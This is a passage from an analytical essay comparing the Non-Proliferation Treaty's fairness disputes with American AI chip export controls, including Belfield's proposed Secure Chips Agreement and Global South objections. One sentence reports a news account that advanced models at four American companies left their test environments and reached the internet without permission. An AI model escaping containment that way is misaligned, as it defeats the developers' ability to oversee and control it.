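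The historian Roland Popp argues that the superpowers dominated the talks for Cold War reasons, and that the "grand bargain" is a later idealisation. A declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive supports him. It places Articles I and II "at the core of the draft treaty" and describes the aim as stopping the further spread of weapons. In *The Road to Prohibition*, an Oxford thesis, Egeland (2017) concedes that Article VI was "a footnote" for the superpowers, but shows that the non-aligned states, those outside the two Cold War alliances, had demanded disarmament from early on. In 1965 they sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations". The American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the Senate in February 1966 that, to his surprise, the non-nuclear states were less interested in guarantees of protection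 than in seeing the nuclear powers disarm.

The superpowers accepted Article VI because many non-aligned states would otherwise have stayed out of the treaty. In Egeland's view, the article did almost nothing for those states' physical security, but it let their governments describe themselves as "equal in waiting" rather than inferior, because the hierarchy was supposed to end.

The nuclear powers later accepted the bargain more explicitly. After the first review conference, in 1975, brought no progress on disarmament, Nigeria and Yugoslavia threatened to leave the treaty. The non-aligned states then secured a special session of the General Assembly in 1978. Its final document linked preventing new nuclear states to eliminating existing arsenals, and assigned duties to both nuclear and non-nuclear states. At the 1980 review conference, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries,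 refused to endorse a final declaration even though the parties had largely agreed on civil nuclear cooperation. Its spokesman said the non-nuclear states had kept their promises while the nuclear powers had not. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, most participants thought the nuclear states had not adequately met their obligations.

The date of the bargain has little effect on the obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states. Even if Popp is right about their motives in 1968, they put Article VI into a binding treaty, endorsed the reciprocal reading in 1978, and committed themselves "unequivocally" in 2000 to eliminating their arsenals. Their record on these commitments is mixed at best. Egeland reports that they would not reaffirm the 1978 document in 1988. Tannenwald reports that in 2005 the United States and other nuclear powers declined to acknowledge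 the disarmament steps they had agreed to in 2000.

### The suppliers write their own rules

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and had not violated the treaty, which it had never joined. The main exporters decided their controls were too loose and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Members agree by consensus on which materials and equipment to control and the terms of sale, then apply these guidelines through their own export laws. Countries outside the group have no vote and no right of appeal.

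Tannenwald calls the group an "export control cartel". Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but the suppliers decide among themselves how much exchange is possible. The strictest limits fall on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, because both can yield material for bombs. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up both permanently to trade with the United States, and supporters of tighter controls now call that agreement the "gold standard". Tannenwald writes that non-nuclear states see the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge behind them. Even South Korea, an American ally, found it unfair that Washington accepted enrichment and reprocessing in Japan but resisted them in Korea.

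The suppliers have a reasonable legal answer. Articles I and III require them to be careful about what they export, and a right to use nuclear energy does not obviously include a right to buy an enrichment plant. Their treatment of India is much harder to defend.

In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to nuclear trade with India if it separated its civil plants from its military ones and opened the civil ones to inspectors. The Suppliers Group's guidelines barred such trade with countries that had not accepted full safeguards, so its members exempted India in September 2008. The exemption let India buy civil technology while keeping its weapons and building more, even though the group had been created in response to India's nuclear test. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, asked for the same exemption but did not get it. Its diplomats have cited India's exemption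 as a reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material.

Supporters of the exemption can point out that Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India has no comparable record. But the suppliers exempted India by name instead of setting a standard that any country with a clean export record could meet. Tannenwald adds that Washington wanted business for its nuclear industry and closer ties with India. Franck demands a principle behind every exception, and one supplier's commercial and strategic advantage does not provide one, because it gives other countries no reason to accept the exemption.

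### "Nuclear apartheid"

India has said it will join the treaty only if the nuclear powers commit to a timetable for eliminating their arsenals. In May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again. Later that year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister who soon became foreign minister, attacked the treaty as "nuclear apartheid" in the journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that the five powers treated their own weapons as a source of security and influence, so they had no good reason to tell India that the same weapons would make it less safe. India lay between China and Pakistan, and no nuclear power had promised to defend it.

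The comparison with apartheid is partly apt. South Africa's government classified people by a trait they could not change, and states cannot change their classification under the treaty either, because it depends on whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by a date that has passed. Egeland notes that most non-aligned states had recently been colonies or dependencies, while none of the former colonial powers was non-aligned. But nearly every state chose to join the treaty, whereas black South Africans never agreed to their classification. The treaty also doesn't divide states by race, since China is among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and Ireland and Sweden are not.

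Egeland's account strengthens the complaint because he finds three ranks in the hierarchy, with the five nuclear powers at the top, their allies in the middle and the non-aligned states at the bottom. Germany and non-aligned states such as Zambia all gave up the right to build a bomb, but Germany has American protection and American bombs on its soil, while Zambia has no nuclear protector.

Tannenwald divides the grievances into procedural justice, which concerns the rules and their enforcement, and distributive justice, which concerns what each side receives. On procedure, the IAEA monitors non-nuclear states and the Security Council can punish them, but no institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one. On distribution, non-nuclear states have less access to the protection of nuclear deterrence, and they now also face pressure to give up some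 peaceful nuclear technology.

She thinks an unequal rule can be fair if there is a principle behind the inequality, and the principle behind the treaty was that the inequality would end. Her main charge is that governments accepted the treaty as a path to a disarmed world, but the nuclear powers now use it to manage the status quo. She argues that the inequality can last a long time but must eventually end.

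The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War stockpiles, which counts against her charge. But the non-nuclear states can take little credit for that. According to Egeland, no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations, so the nuclear powers decided on the cuts alone or with each other.

The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most of the developing world, has also complained about having no voice. In 1977 Bangladesh's delegate objected to smaller states being "mere spectators" of disarmament. The 1978 special session ended the superpowers' permanent chairmanship of the Geneva talks and admitted more countries. The superpowers then moved nearly all their serious negotiations into private bilateral talks, so the non-aligned states gained seats in a forum that mattered less.

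Conservative critics of arms control regard much of this complaint as a pretext. They think countries seek the bomb for security reasons and that American restraint would not change their minds. Tannenwald answers that states with no weapons programme, including Brazil and Egypt, make the same complaints. She also finds that the grievance leads non-nuclear states to resist stronger inspections that they might otherwise accept. The critics may well be right about North Korea, but that doesn't settle whether Brazil has a fair complaint.

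### What the defenders say

The treaty's defenders first argue that states consented to it. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a reprint of the resolution in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The roll call published by the IAEA lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as opposed, and Argentina, Brazil, France, India and 13 African states as abstaining. All of these countries except India later joined. Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have also stayed out.

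The parties renewed their consent on 11 May 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely after 25 years of seeing how the nuclear powers behaved. The treaty had 178 members when the extension conference opened (ACRONYM, *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1995). Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, doubt that this consent was free. They argue that most states wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament, but the United States and its allies defeated them through "arm-twisting" and divide-and-rule tactics. After the Soviet collapse, a reluctant government could no longer threaten to side with Moscow.

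Some of the weaker parties did bargain successfully. Tannenwald recounts that Arab states let the treaty's extension pass without a vote only after the conference adopted a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. That zone still does not exist. The extension also took away the non-nuclear states' best leverage, because the nuclear powers no longer needed them to renew the treaty. Their consent explains why they have a duty to keep their own promises, but it is a weak defence of the five nuclear powers' delay in disarming, because the treaty the non-nuclear states agreed to included Article VI.

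A better defence is that the treaty protects non-nuclear states from one another. If Brazil and Argentina both renounce the bomb and accept inspections, neither has to fear that the other is building one, whatever Washington and Moscow do with their arsenals. Egeland himself counts this implicit bargain among the non-nuclear states as one of the conditions for the treaty's adoption. The bargain benefits small countries most, because they could least afford an arms race. It offers much less to a country whose rival never joined, a complaint Arab governments make about Israel.

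Finally, the treaty's defenders point to how few states have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. There are nine today. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects as American dominance fades, reports that more than 30 states have explored the nuclear option, but only four outside the original five now have weapons. It gives much of the credit to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, and alliances also reduced the need for national arsenals, so we can't tell from the count how much the treaty itself achieved. Even if its effect was large, that would be a reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but not to let the original five keep theirs forever.

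### Three failed review conferences

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The last three conferences ended without one. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Russia blocked the 2022 text because it mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had occupied.

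The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft up for adoption because he saw no consensus. He said "a very important reason" was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

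Each side could accuse the other of undermining the treaty. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the American delegate said Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states, one of which has never joined the treaty, had bombed facilities open to inspection under the treaty.

Disarmament was a large part of the dispute, though it did not cause the final deadlock. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of arsenal expansion, a call for a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and the principle that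 indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That last principle sums up the objection that the treaty is discriminatory.

*Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, also names Iran as the primary cause, but argues that another dispute might have blocked the text anyway. It warns that many non-nuclear states will conclude that the five nuclear powers care only about keeping the bomb from others. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. But the available accounts do not show non-nuclear states blocking the text over disarmament, so the failure is better evidence of conflict over Iran than of a revolt by those states.

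On the last day of the conference, the United States proposed saving the part of the draft on how the parties review the treaty. That part would have introduced face-to-face discussion of the nuclear powers' own reports at the next conference, in 2031. Chatham House says Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal. China's delegate objected to picking out one part of a package.

### A treaty with one class

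On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans all its parties alike from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Egeland sees the prohibition treaty as a possible break with a pattern. In the 1970s and again in the 1990s, non-nuclear states protested, the nuclear powers offered new forums or promises, and the protesters accepted. These concessions made the hierarchy easier to tolerate and so helped it last. In 2017 the protesters instead wrote a treaty without the nuclear powers' permission. Its members are formally equal, but none of them had nuclear weapons to give up.

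## How far does chip control resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear weapons have become the most common analogy for AI, ahead of dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this writing compares the technologies, whereas the charge of discrimination compares two sets of rules, which can be unfair in the same way even if they control very different things. The technology still matters because it affects whether a supplier has a good reason to refuse a buyer.

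The table sets the NPT beside the American chip controls.

| | NPT | American chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 191 parties joined | Importing states never agreed |
| Classes of state | Five nuclear-weapon states and the rest | Countries that need a licence and countries that do not; companies from embargoed countries need one everywhere |
| Peaceful use | A right for all parties (Article IV) | No right, but some exemptions |
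| Restraint by the privileged | A duty to negotiate disarmament (Article VI) | None |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | No international inspectors; sellers and data centres check customers |
| Duration | Indefinite since 1995 | Until Washington changes the rules |
| Exit | Three months' notice | Nothing to leave; buyers can only avoid American technology |
| Who decides | The parties, though any of the five can veto an amendment | US officials |

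### Where chip control fares worse

The superpowers dominated the NPT talks, but the non-aligned states still obtained Article VI, which commits parties to pursue disarmament negotiations. Nobody negotiated the chip controls with Malaysia or Brazil, which in November 2026 got sixty days to comment on a rule that already applied to their companies. They also can't withdraw from the controls, as parties can from the NPT, because the controls aren't an agreement they joined.

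Chip control has no counterpart to Article IV, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. An Indonesian university that wants H100s for medical research needs a licence like any other Indonesian-owned buyer. The exemption for recommendation systems applies only to the limit on remote computing, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that companies must report when they use it. Nuclear suppliers have narrowed Article IV in practice, as South Korea found when it wanted to enrich uranium, but South Korea could at least cite a treaty right that Indonesia lacks for chips.

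A more important difference is that chip controls have no equivalent of the treaty's Article VI, which commits the nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The nuclear powers have done little to honour that article, but other governments have been able to cite it against them for half a century. No supplier state has promised to limit its own computing power, or to lift the controls once some danger has passed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it called the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and committed itself to spreading American technology for legitimate commerce. A government can hold that aim in good faith, but the aim gives importing states no reason to expect the inequality to end.

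Chip controls can also change much faster than the NPT, which its parties have never amended. The US Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the licensing list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an even shorter route, in which BIS tells a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk and so need a licence.

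*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an example of this kind of control from outside the chip trade. A US government letter required a licence before any foreign person could receive the AI company Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The lowest class of state also has an odd basis. It consists of countries under an American arms embargo, which the State Department identifies in notices about weapons sales. Some of them, such as Cuba, are embargoed for reasons unrelated to AI.

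Countries that import chips escape the cost and intrusion of nuclear-style safeguards, but they also lose a way to clear themselves of suspicion. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying compliance with the NPT among the IAEA's purposes, and Brazil can use a clean IAEA record to answer its neighbours. It has no equivalent answer to the American claim that chips sent there are likely to be diverted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. BIS therefore relies on data centres' own records of their customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects many honest buyers to want chips that can prove compliance with a licence.

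Chip control is only four years old, and the NPT itself began with little effective verification. An essay excerpted in Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". At that time, France and China, two of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, had not yet joined.

### Where chip control fares better

The NPT forbids non-nuclear states to have nuclear weapons. Chip control mostly works by requiring a licence, and exports to most countries don't need one. Even a data centre that wants to rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies can apply, and BIS reviews such applications case by case. Comparing chips with nuclear weapons is somewhat too favourable to chip control, because a chip is more like a centrifuge, an input with both civil and military uses. But nuclear suppliers rarely sell enrichment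 plants to countries that lack them, so the terms for chips are still looser.

Companies can also rent compute without owning a chip. A start-up in Nairobi can train a model in an Irish data centre, whereas Article I of the NPT forbids a nuclear power from handing over control of a warhead, even temporarily. Rental gives weaker access than ownership, because the customer depends on the provider and on any government that can give the provider orders. Anthropic's foreign customers, for example, lost access to its models although they had done nothing wrong.

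A country's status under the chip rules can change, whereas India can never become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In 2026, BIS promoted the United Arab Emirates, relaxed its policy on sales to China and restricted Singapore.

The list of supplier states has no cutoff date, either. Brazil promised under the NPT never to build a bomb, but it has made no such promise about chips, so it is legally free to become a supplier. In practice, the group is nearly closed because joining it would be extremely hard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The controls on chip-making equipment are also meant to stop China from building another.

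### A suppliers' group without a treaty

Chip control resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the NPT. Like chip control, the Group restricts inputs through national export laws and gives buyers no vote, and its exception for India is much like the BIS exemption for named Emirati companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, cites the Group as a precedent, along with CoCom, whose Cold War embargo covered semiconductors.

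The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, whereas the United States writes most of the chip rules and applies them even inside Taiwanese factories. The Group's controls also rest on a treaty under which exporters must take care and importers have a right to peaceful use of nuclear technology. A country refused nuclear exports can argue that the suppliers have read the treaty too strictly, but a country refused chips has no such treaty to cite.

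The supply of chips is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear parts. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He sees this as a practical advantage, because fewer firms are easier to watch. But it leaves a refused buyer with fewer alternatives, so suppliers of AI chips need better reasons for refusing than suppliers of nuclear parts.

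Critics of chip control should object to the discretion it gives officials, not only to its unequal treatment of countries. The NPT sets out different rights for two classes of state in a text both signed, whereas chip control lets a few officials decide which sales to allow, and their decisions sort buyers into classes. A fairer list of countries would improve the results but would not limit the officials' discretion.

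### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, proposes turning the export controls into an agreement that states can join. The first step would be an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to write safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not met those standards. Article III of the NPT sets a similar condition on exports of nuclear material.

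To get the chips, a state would have to track those on its territory and regulate its AI developers according to the agency's standards. Belfield expects that companies would have to notify their government of training runs above about 10^26 arithmetic operations, protect the finished model from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.

A state that followed the rules could buy large amounts of compute, and one that broke them would lose its supply until it complied again. Belfield thinks this threat would work because new generations of chips arrive so fast that a state cut off from them would soon fall behind, even if it had hoarded older ones.

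He would build the system in four stages. Suppliers would start with a registry, which could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would then check who holds each chip. Next, chips would carry security features. One would answer a timed signal, and a late answer would show that the chip was too far away. Another would slow or stop the chip unless it kept receiving a digital certificate, so suppliers could disable a diverted batch. Only in the last stage would members withhold chips from states outside the agency.

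Such an agreement would fill several gaps in the present controls. Importing states could join it and obtain a ruling on their compliance. The agency's duty to share benefits would partly serve the purpose of the treaty's Article IV. The suppliers' own developers would also follow the agency's standards, whereas IAEA inspectors see very little of the nuclear powers' facilities.

Belfield concedes that critics could attack his proposed agreement as they attack the NPT, for an "unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He cites Egeland on this criticism, and he expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia to resent any limit. He replies that exclusion need not be permanent, and that his agreement offers China a way back, while the existing controls cut it off completely. The second reply has weakened since BIS began reviewing sales of H200-class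 chips to China case by case. He adds that critics must take into account that the existing controls already affect the whole world and have support from both American parties.

That reply shows only that the agreement would be fairer than the present controls, which is a low standard. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, so many importing states would meet standards that others had written. He also observes that once the regime existed, states would want to join "whether they initially agreed with it or not". Buchanan and Keohane discount such barely voluntary consent. In the same paper, Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, which would again create a privileged group.

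The writer Sebastian Mallaby has since similarly called for "an AI equivalent" of the NPT, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Free Beacon. The piece rejects the idea, arguing that American protection did far more than the treaty to keep allies from building bombs. If that is right, it partly supports Belfield's proposal, because his agreement would give its members something they want instead of relying on a promise.

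### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for abandoning the nuclear model. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may catch up, and anyone can copy published models. Third, the military value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not.

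*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) focuses on the distinction between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without producing bomb material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that build on this distinction. AI has no equivalent, because a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI, as the Outer Space Treaty restricts what states do in orbit.

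Klyman and Piliero are right that there is a contrast, but they overstate it. Civil plants do enrich uranium, which is why Article IV of the treaty has caused so much trouble. Klyman and Piliero also accept that governments can control compute, since only a few countries make the necessary chips. Their doubt is about what happens after a model is released, when chip controls can do little.

AI Frontiers and Belfield disagree mainly about how long the chokepoint will last. AI Frontiers calls the present suppliers' lead temporary, while Belfield expects it to last for the foreseeable future. If AI Frontiers is right, denying access to chips gains a few years at most, and defenders of the policy need to explain how they would use that time. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but it treats that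 possibility as unproven.

How well the nuclear comparison fits may depend on which AI a rule covers. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation report, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, is expensive and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. A training run on 100,000 H100s arguably meets all three conditions, while a hospital's scheduling software meets none, although it may run on the same kind of chip.

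Even for the dangerous kind, governments may find consent harder to win than they did in 1968. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian news report on an essay in Foreign Affairs, notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Four American companies have disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and got onto the internet without permission. The disclosures alarmed Washington, but the incidents have so far involved no large-scale damage. Governments would therefore be asked to give up access to compute to prevent a harm they have not yet seen.

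### What broad civil use does to the case for denial

Because AI has so many uses, denying a country compute harms it more than denying it enrichment technology. A country that cannot enrich uranium can still import reactor fuel or burn gas, but one without enough compute may fall behind in medicine, farming and public administration at the same time, and no single substitute would make up the loss.

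Most uses of AI are harmless, so refusing chips to a whole country blocks many harmless projects for each dangerous one. This weakens the argument that refusal is necessary. If older or openly published models can already do the dangerous things, refusal may not prevent them either.

Defenders of the controls can instead argue from the same facts that, if nobody can separate peaceful AI from military AI once a model is running, the chip is the last point at which control is possible. Belfield adds that the burden is small, because the most advanced chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But much of the training and running of large models is done on those few chips, so their small share understates what a country loses when it is refused them.

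Both arguments favour controls that tighten with the amount of compute and with evidence about the recipient. The November rule only partly does this. A data centre in Germany can rent hundreds of H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, while a Brazilian-owned company needs one to import a single H100. BIS could justify checks on where chips go after reaching Brazil, since they might end up in China while a rented chip stays in Germany, but it could hardly justify requiring a licence for every small order.

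### Which objections survive

Chip controls do not fix countries' status permanently by a past date, as critics say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because Washington can move countries up or down and has done both. A narrower complaint does apply to chips, because the controls on chip-making equipment make it harder for anyone else to become a supplier, and against China that is their purpose.

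Critics of the NPT also accuse the five nuclear powers of breaking their promise to pursue disarmament. The chip suppliers have made no comparable promise, whereas the non-nuclear states at least obtained one in return for their signatures. The objection that one side accepts all the restraint is therefore stronger against chip control than against the NPT.

Most countries today have little basis for charging that the regime withholds the benefits of a technology, since they can buy chips without a licence or rent compute abroad. Brazilian or Malaysian companies have some basis for the charge, and they would have more if Washington lengthened the list or stopped foreigners from renting compute.

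The objection that suppliers treat buyers differently without explanation or appeal holds up best. It applies whether or not AI resembles nuclear weapons, because BIS treats American-owned and Malaysian-owned data centres in Johor differently regardless of how they use their chips. To meet this objection, suppliers would have to publish a standard that any country could satisfy and let someone else judge whether a country had met it. They could do this without selling chips to an adversary.

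## What do governments and scholars in the Global South object to?

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singapore usually negotiates alongside them at the United Nations, although it is richer than most of Europe. Critics in these countries object that the United States classifies states without consulting them, harms states it is not targeting, deepens their dependence on foreign cloud companies and presses them to side with it against China. A large gap in compute underlies these complaints, but chip controls cause only part of it.

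### How unequal is access?

In 2025 researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. The gap is likely to last. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) found that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific host over 90 per cent of the leading firms' projected AI compute. The Global South's share is somewhat larger than this figure implies, since the Asia-Pacific includes Malaysia as well as Japan.

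A country can also host compute that it doesn't control. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud regions (groups of data centres serving one area) in Singapore and India, and run or have announced them in Indonesia. Even when the servers are in Indonesia, an American company decides who may use them and must obey American law.

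Africa has much less of either kind. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres of all types in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. African companies and researchers have mostly rented computing power in Europe or the United States. According to the same study, unreliable electricity is a major bottleneck. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and even South Africa has had to schedule power cuts.

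Chip controls explain very little of this shortage, since Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do not need an American licence to import advanced chips. Their main obstacle is cost. An H100 has typically sold for $25,000 or more, so a thousand of them cost at least $25 million, not counting the building, cooling or power. Skills and institutions matter too, and The Cairo Review itself argues that AI infrastructure is valuable mainly to countries that can put it to good public use.

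Research papers show a similar pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the computing power reported in papers at leading language processing conferences. Papers involving China, Canada, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were the most likely to rank in the top fifth for computing power in their year. The list includes China despite the controls and the Emirates despite their small population. The figures leave out researchers who never had enough compute to write such a paper, so they provide little information about the poorest countries.

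The controls helped attract compute to Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies rented chips there that they could not buy at home. *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, cites UN figures that put Thailand and Malaysia among the world's top recipients of data-centre investment in the first nine months of 2025, with $9 billion and $4 billion respectively. Both countries therefore had a lot to lose when Washington restricted the trade its earlier rules had encouraged.

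### Classification without consent

In a June 2026 Völkerrechtsblog essay on "rationed" access, Shivam Kumar, who studies law at the University of Allahabad in India, objects to classification without consent or appeal. He leaves open whether chip controls are good policy and accepts that they may serve real security interests.

Kumar also observes that the ranks closely follow a country's political alignment with Washington, and that companies outside the favoured group cannot remove the uncertainty by obeying the rules, because American domestic politics keeps changing them. In January 2026, six days after BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China, a House of Representatives committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of newer chips there for two years.

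Kumar's account of the current law is inaccurate because it relies on the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. He reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule, but says its objectives continued to govern licensing decisions. Exporters didn't need a licence for most countries in his middle tier, so there were no such decisions for those countries.

The November 2026 rule supports his argument better than the example he chose. It singles out five countries instead of more than a hundred, but BIS does enforce it, and none of the five agreed to the classification.

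At a minimum, Kumar wants a published and principled basis for classifying countries, a role for the affected states in setting it, and a way to have decisions reviewed. He is encouraged by the IAEA, which shows that states can place a technology with military uses under international oversight, but he complains that the nuclear powers keep permanent seats on its board.

Kumar admits that his own proposal would create "a new sorting system", which narrows his complaint. If every workable system sorts countries, sorting alone can't be what makes chip controls wrong. Indonesia has no dedicated export control law, so it might do badly under Kumar's criteria too. But it would know which law to pass, and it could ask a reviewer other than BIS whether that law was good enough.

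### How the five listed countries responded

Two Singaporean ministries answered within hours in a joint statement. They called the city a "trusted international business hub" and said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that the ministries were also exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

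According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it tracks the chips in its own data centres and would help American officials to check them. He could accept losing some of the trade booked through Singapore, but he was worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use themselves. That day his digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for continued access.

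The other Southeast Asian governments were no more defiant. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said her country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" of American goods to China and would look more closely at data centres (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects. Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported, and its minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply.

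Brazil came closest to challenging the rule. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that President Lula's government was undecided but had not ruled out negotiating over the rule or contesting it. The newspaper found little alarm among officials, who recognised that American control of the supply gives Washington great influence over who can buy chips.

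None of these officials publicly denied that the United States has the right to control the chips. They may accept the controls as legitimate, but a simpler explanation is that attacking the rule could make it harder for companies at home to get chips, because BIS weighs a government's cooperation when it reviews licence applications. Wong's and Kirida's statements are good evidence that their governments want to keep buying, but much weaker evidence of what they think of Washington's right to decide.

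Singapore has complained that its cooperation with the US is one-sided. Its home affairs ministry said that the FBI and the US Justice Department had done little to help a Singaporean investigation despite repeated requests, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. The investigation covers several companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of sending Nvidia chips to China, which denies wrongdoing. Washington can consider Singapore's record of cooperation when deciding on licences, but Singapore has no comparable way to respond to Washington's record.

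### Harm to countries that are not the target

Investors reacted at once, and on 17 November shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom, each fell by nearly 20 per cent. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI infrastructure, lost almost 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The same report puts data-centre investment in Malaysia since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit, or about £71.5 billion. The falls show that investors were frightened, but one day of trading can't establish how much business Malaysia will eventually lose.

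Washington meant to stop some of that business. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that operators with Chinese-owned customers would suffer most, because they now need a separate licence to serve those customers on a large scale. Malaysian operators can fairly say that renting to Chinese companies seemed lawful when they built their data centres, though BIS disputes this.

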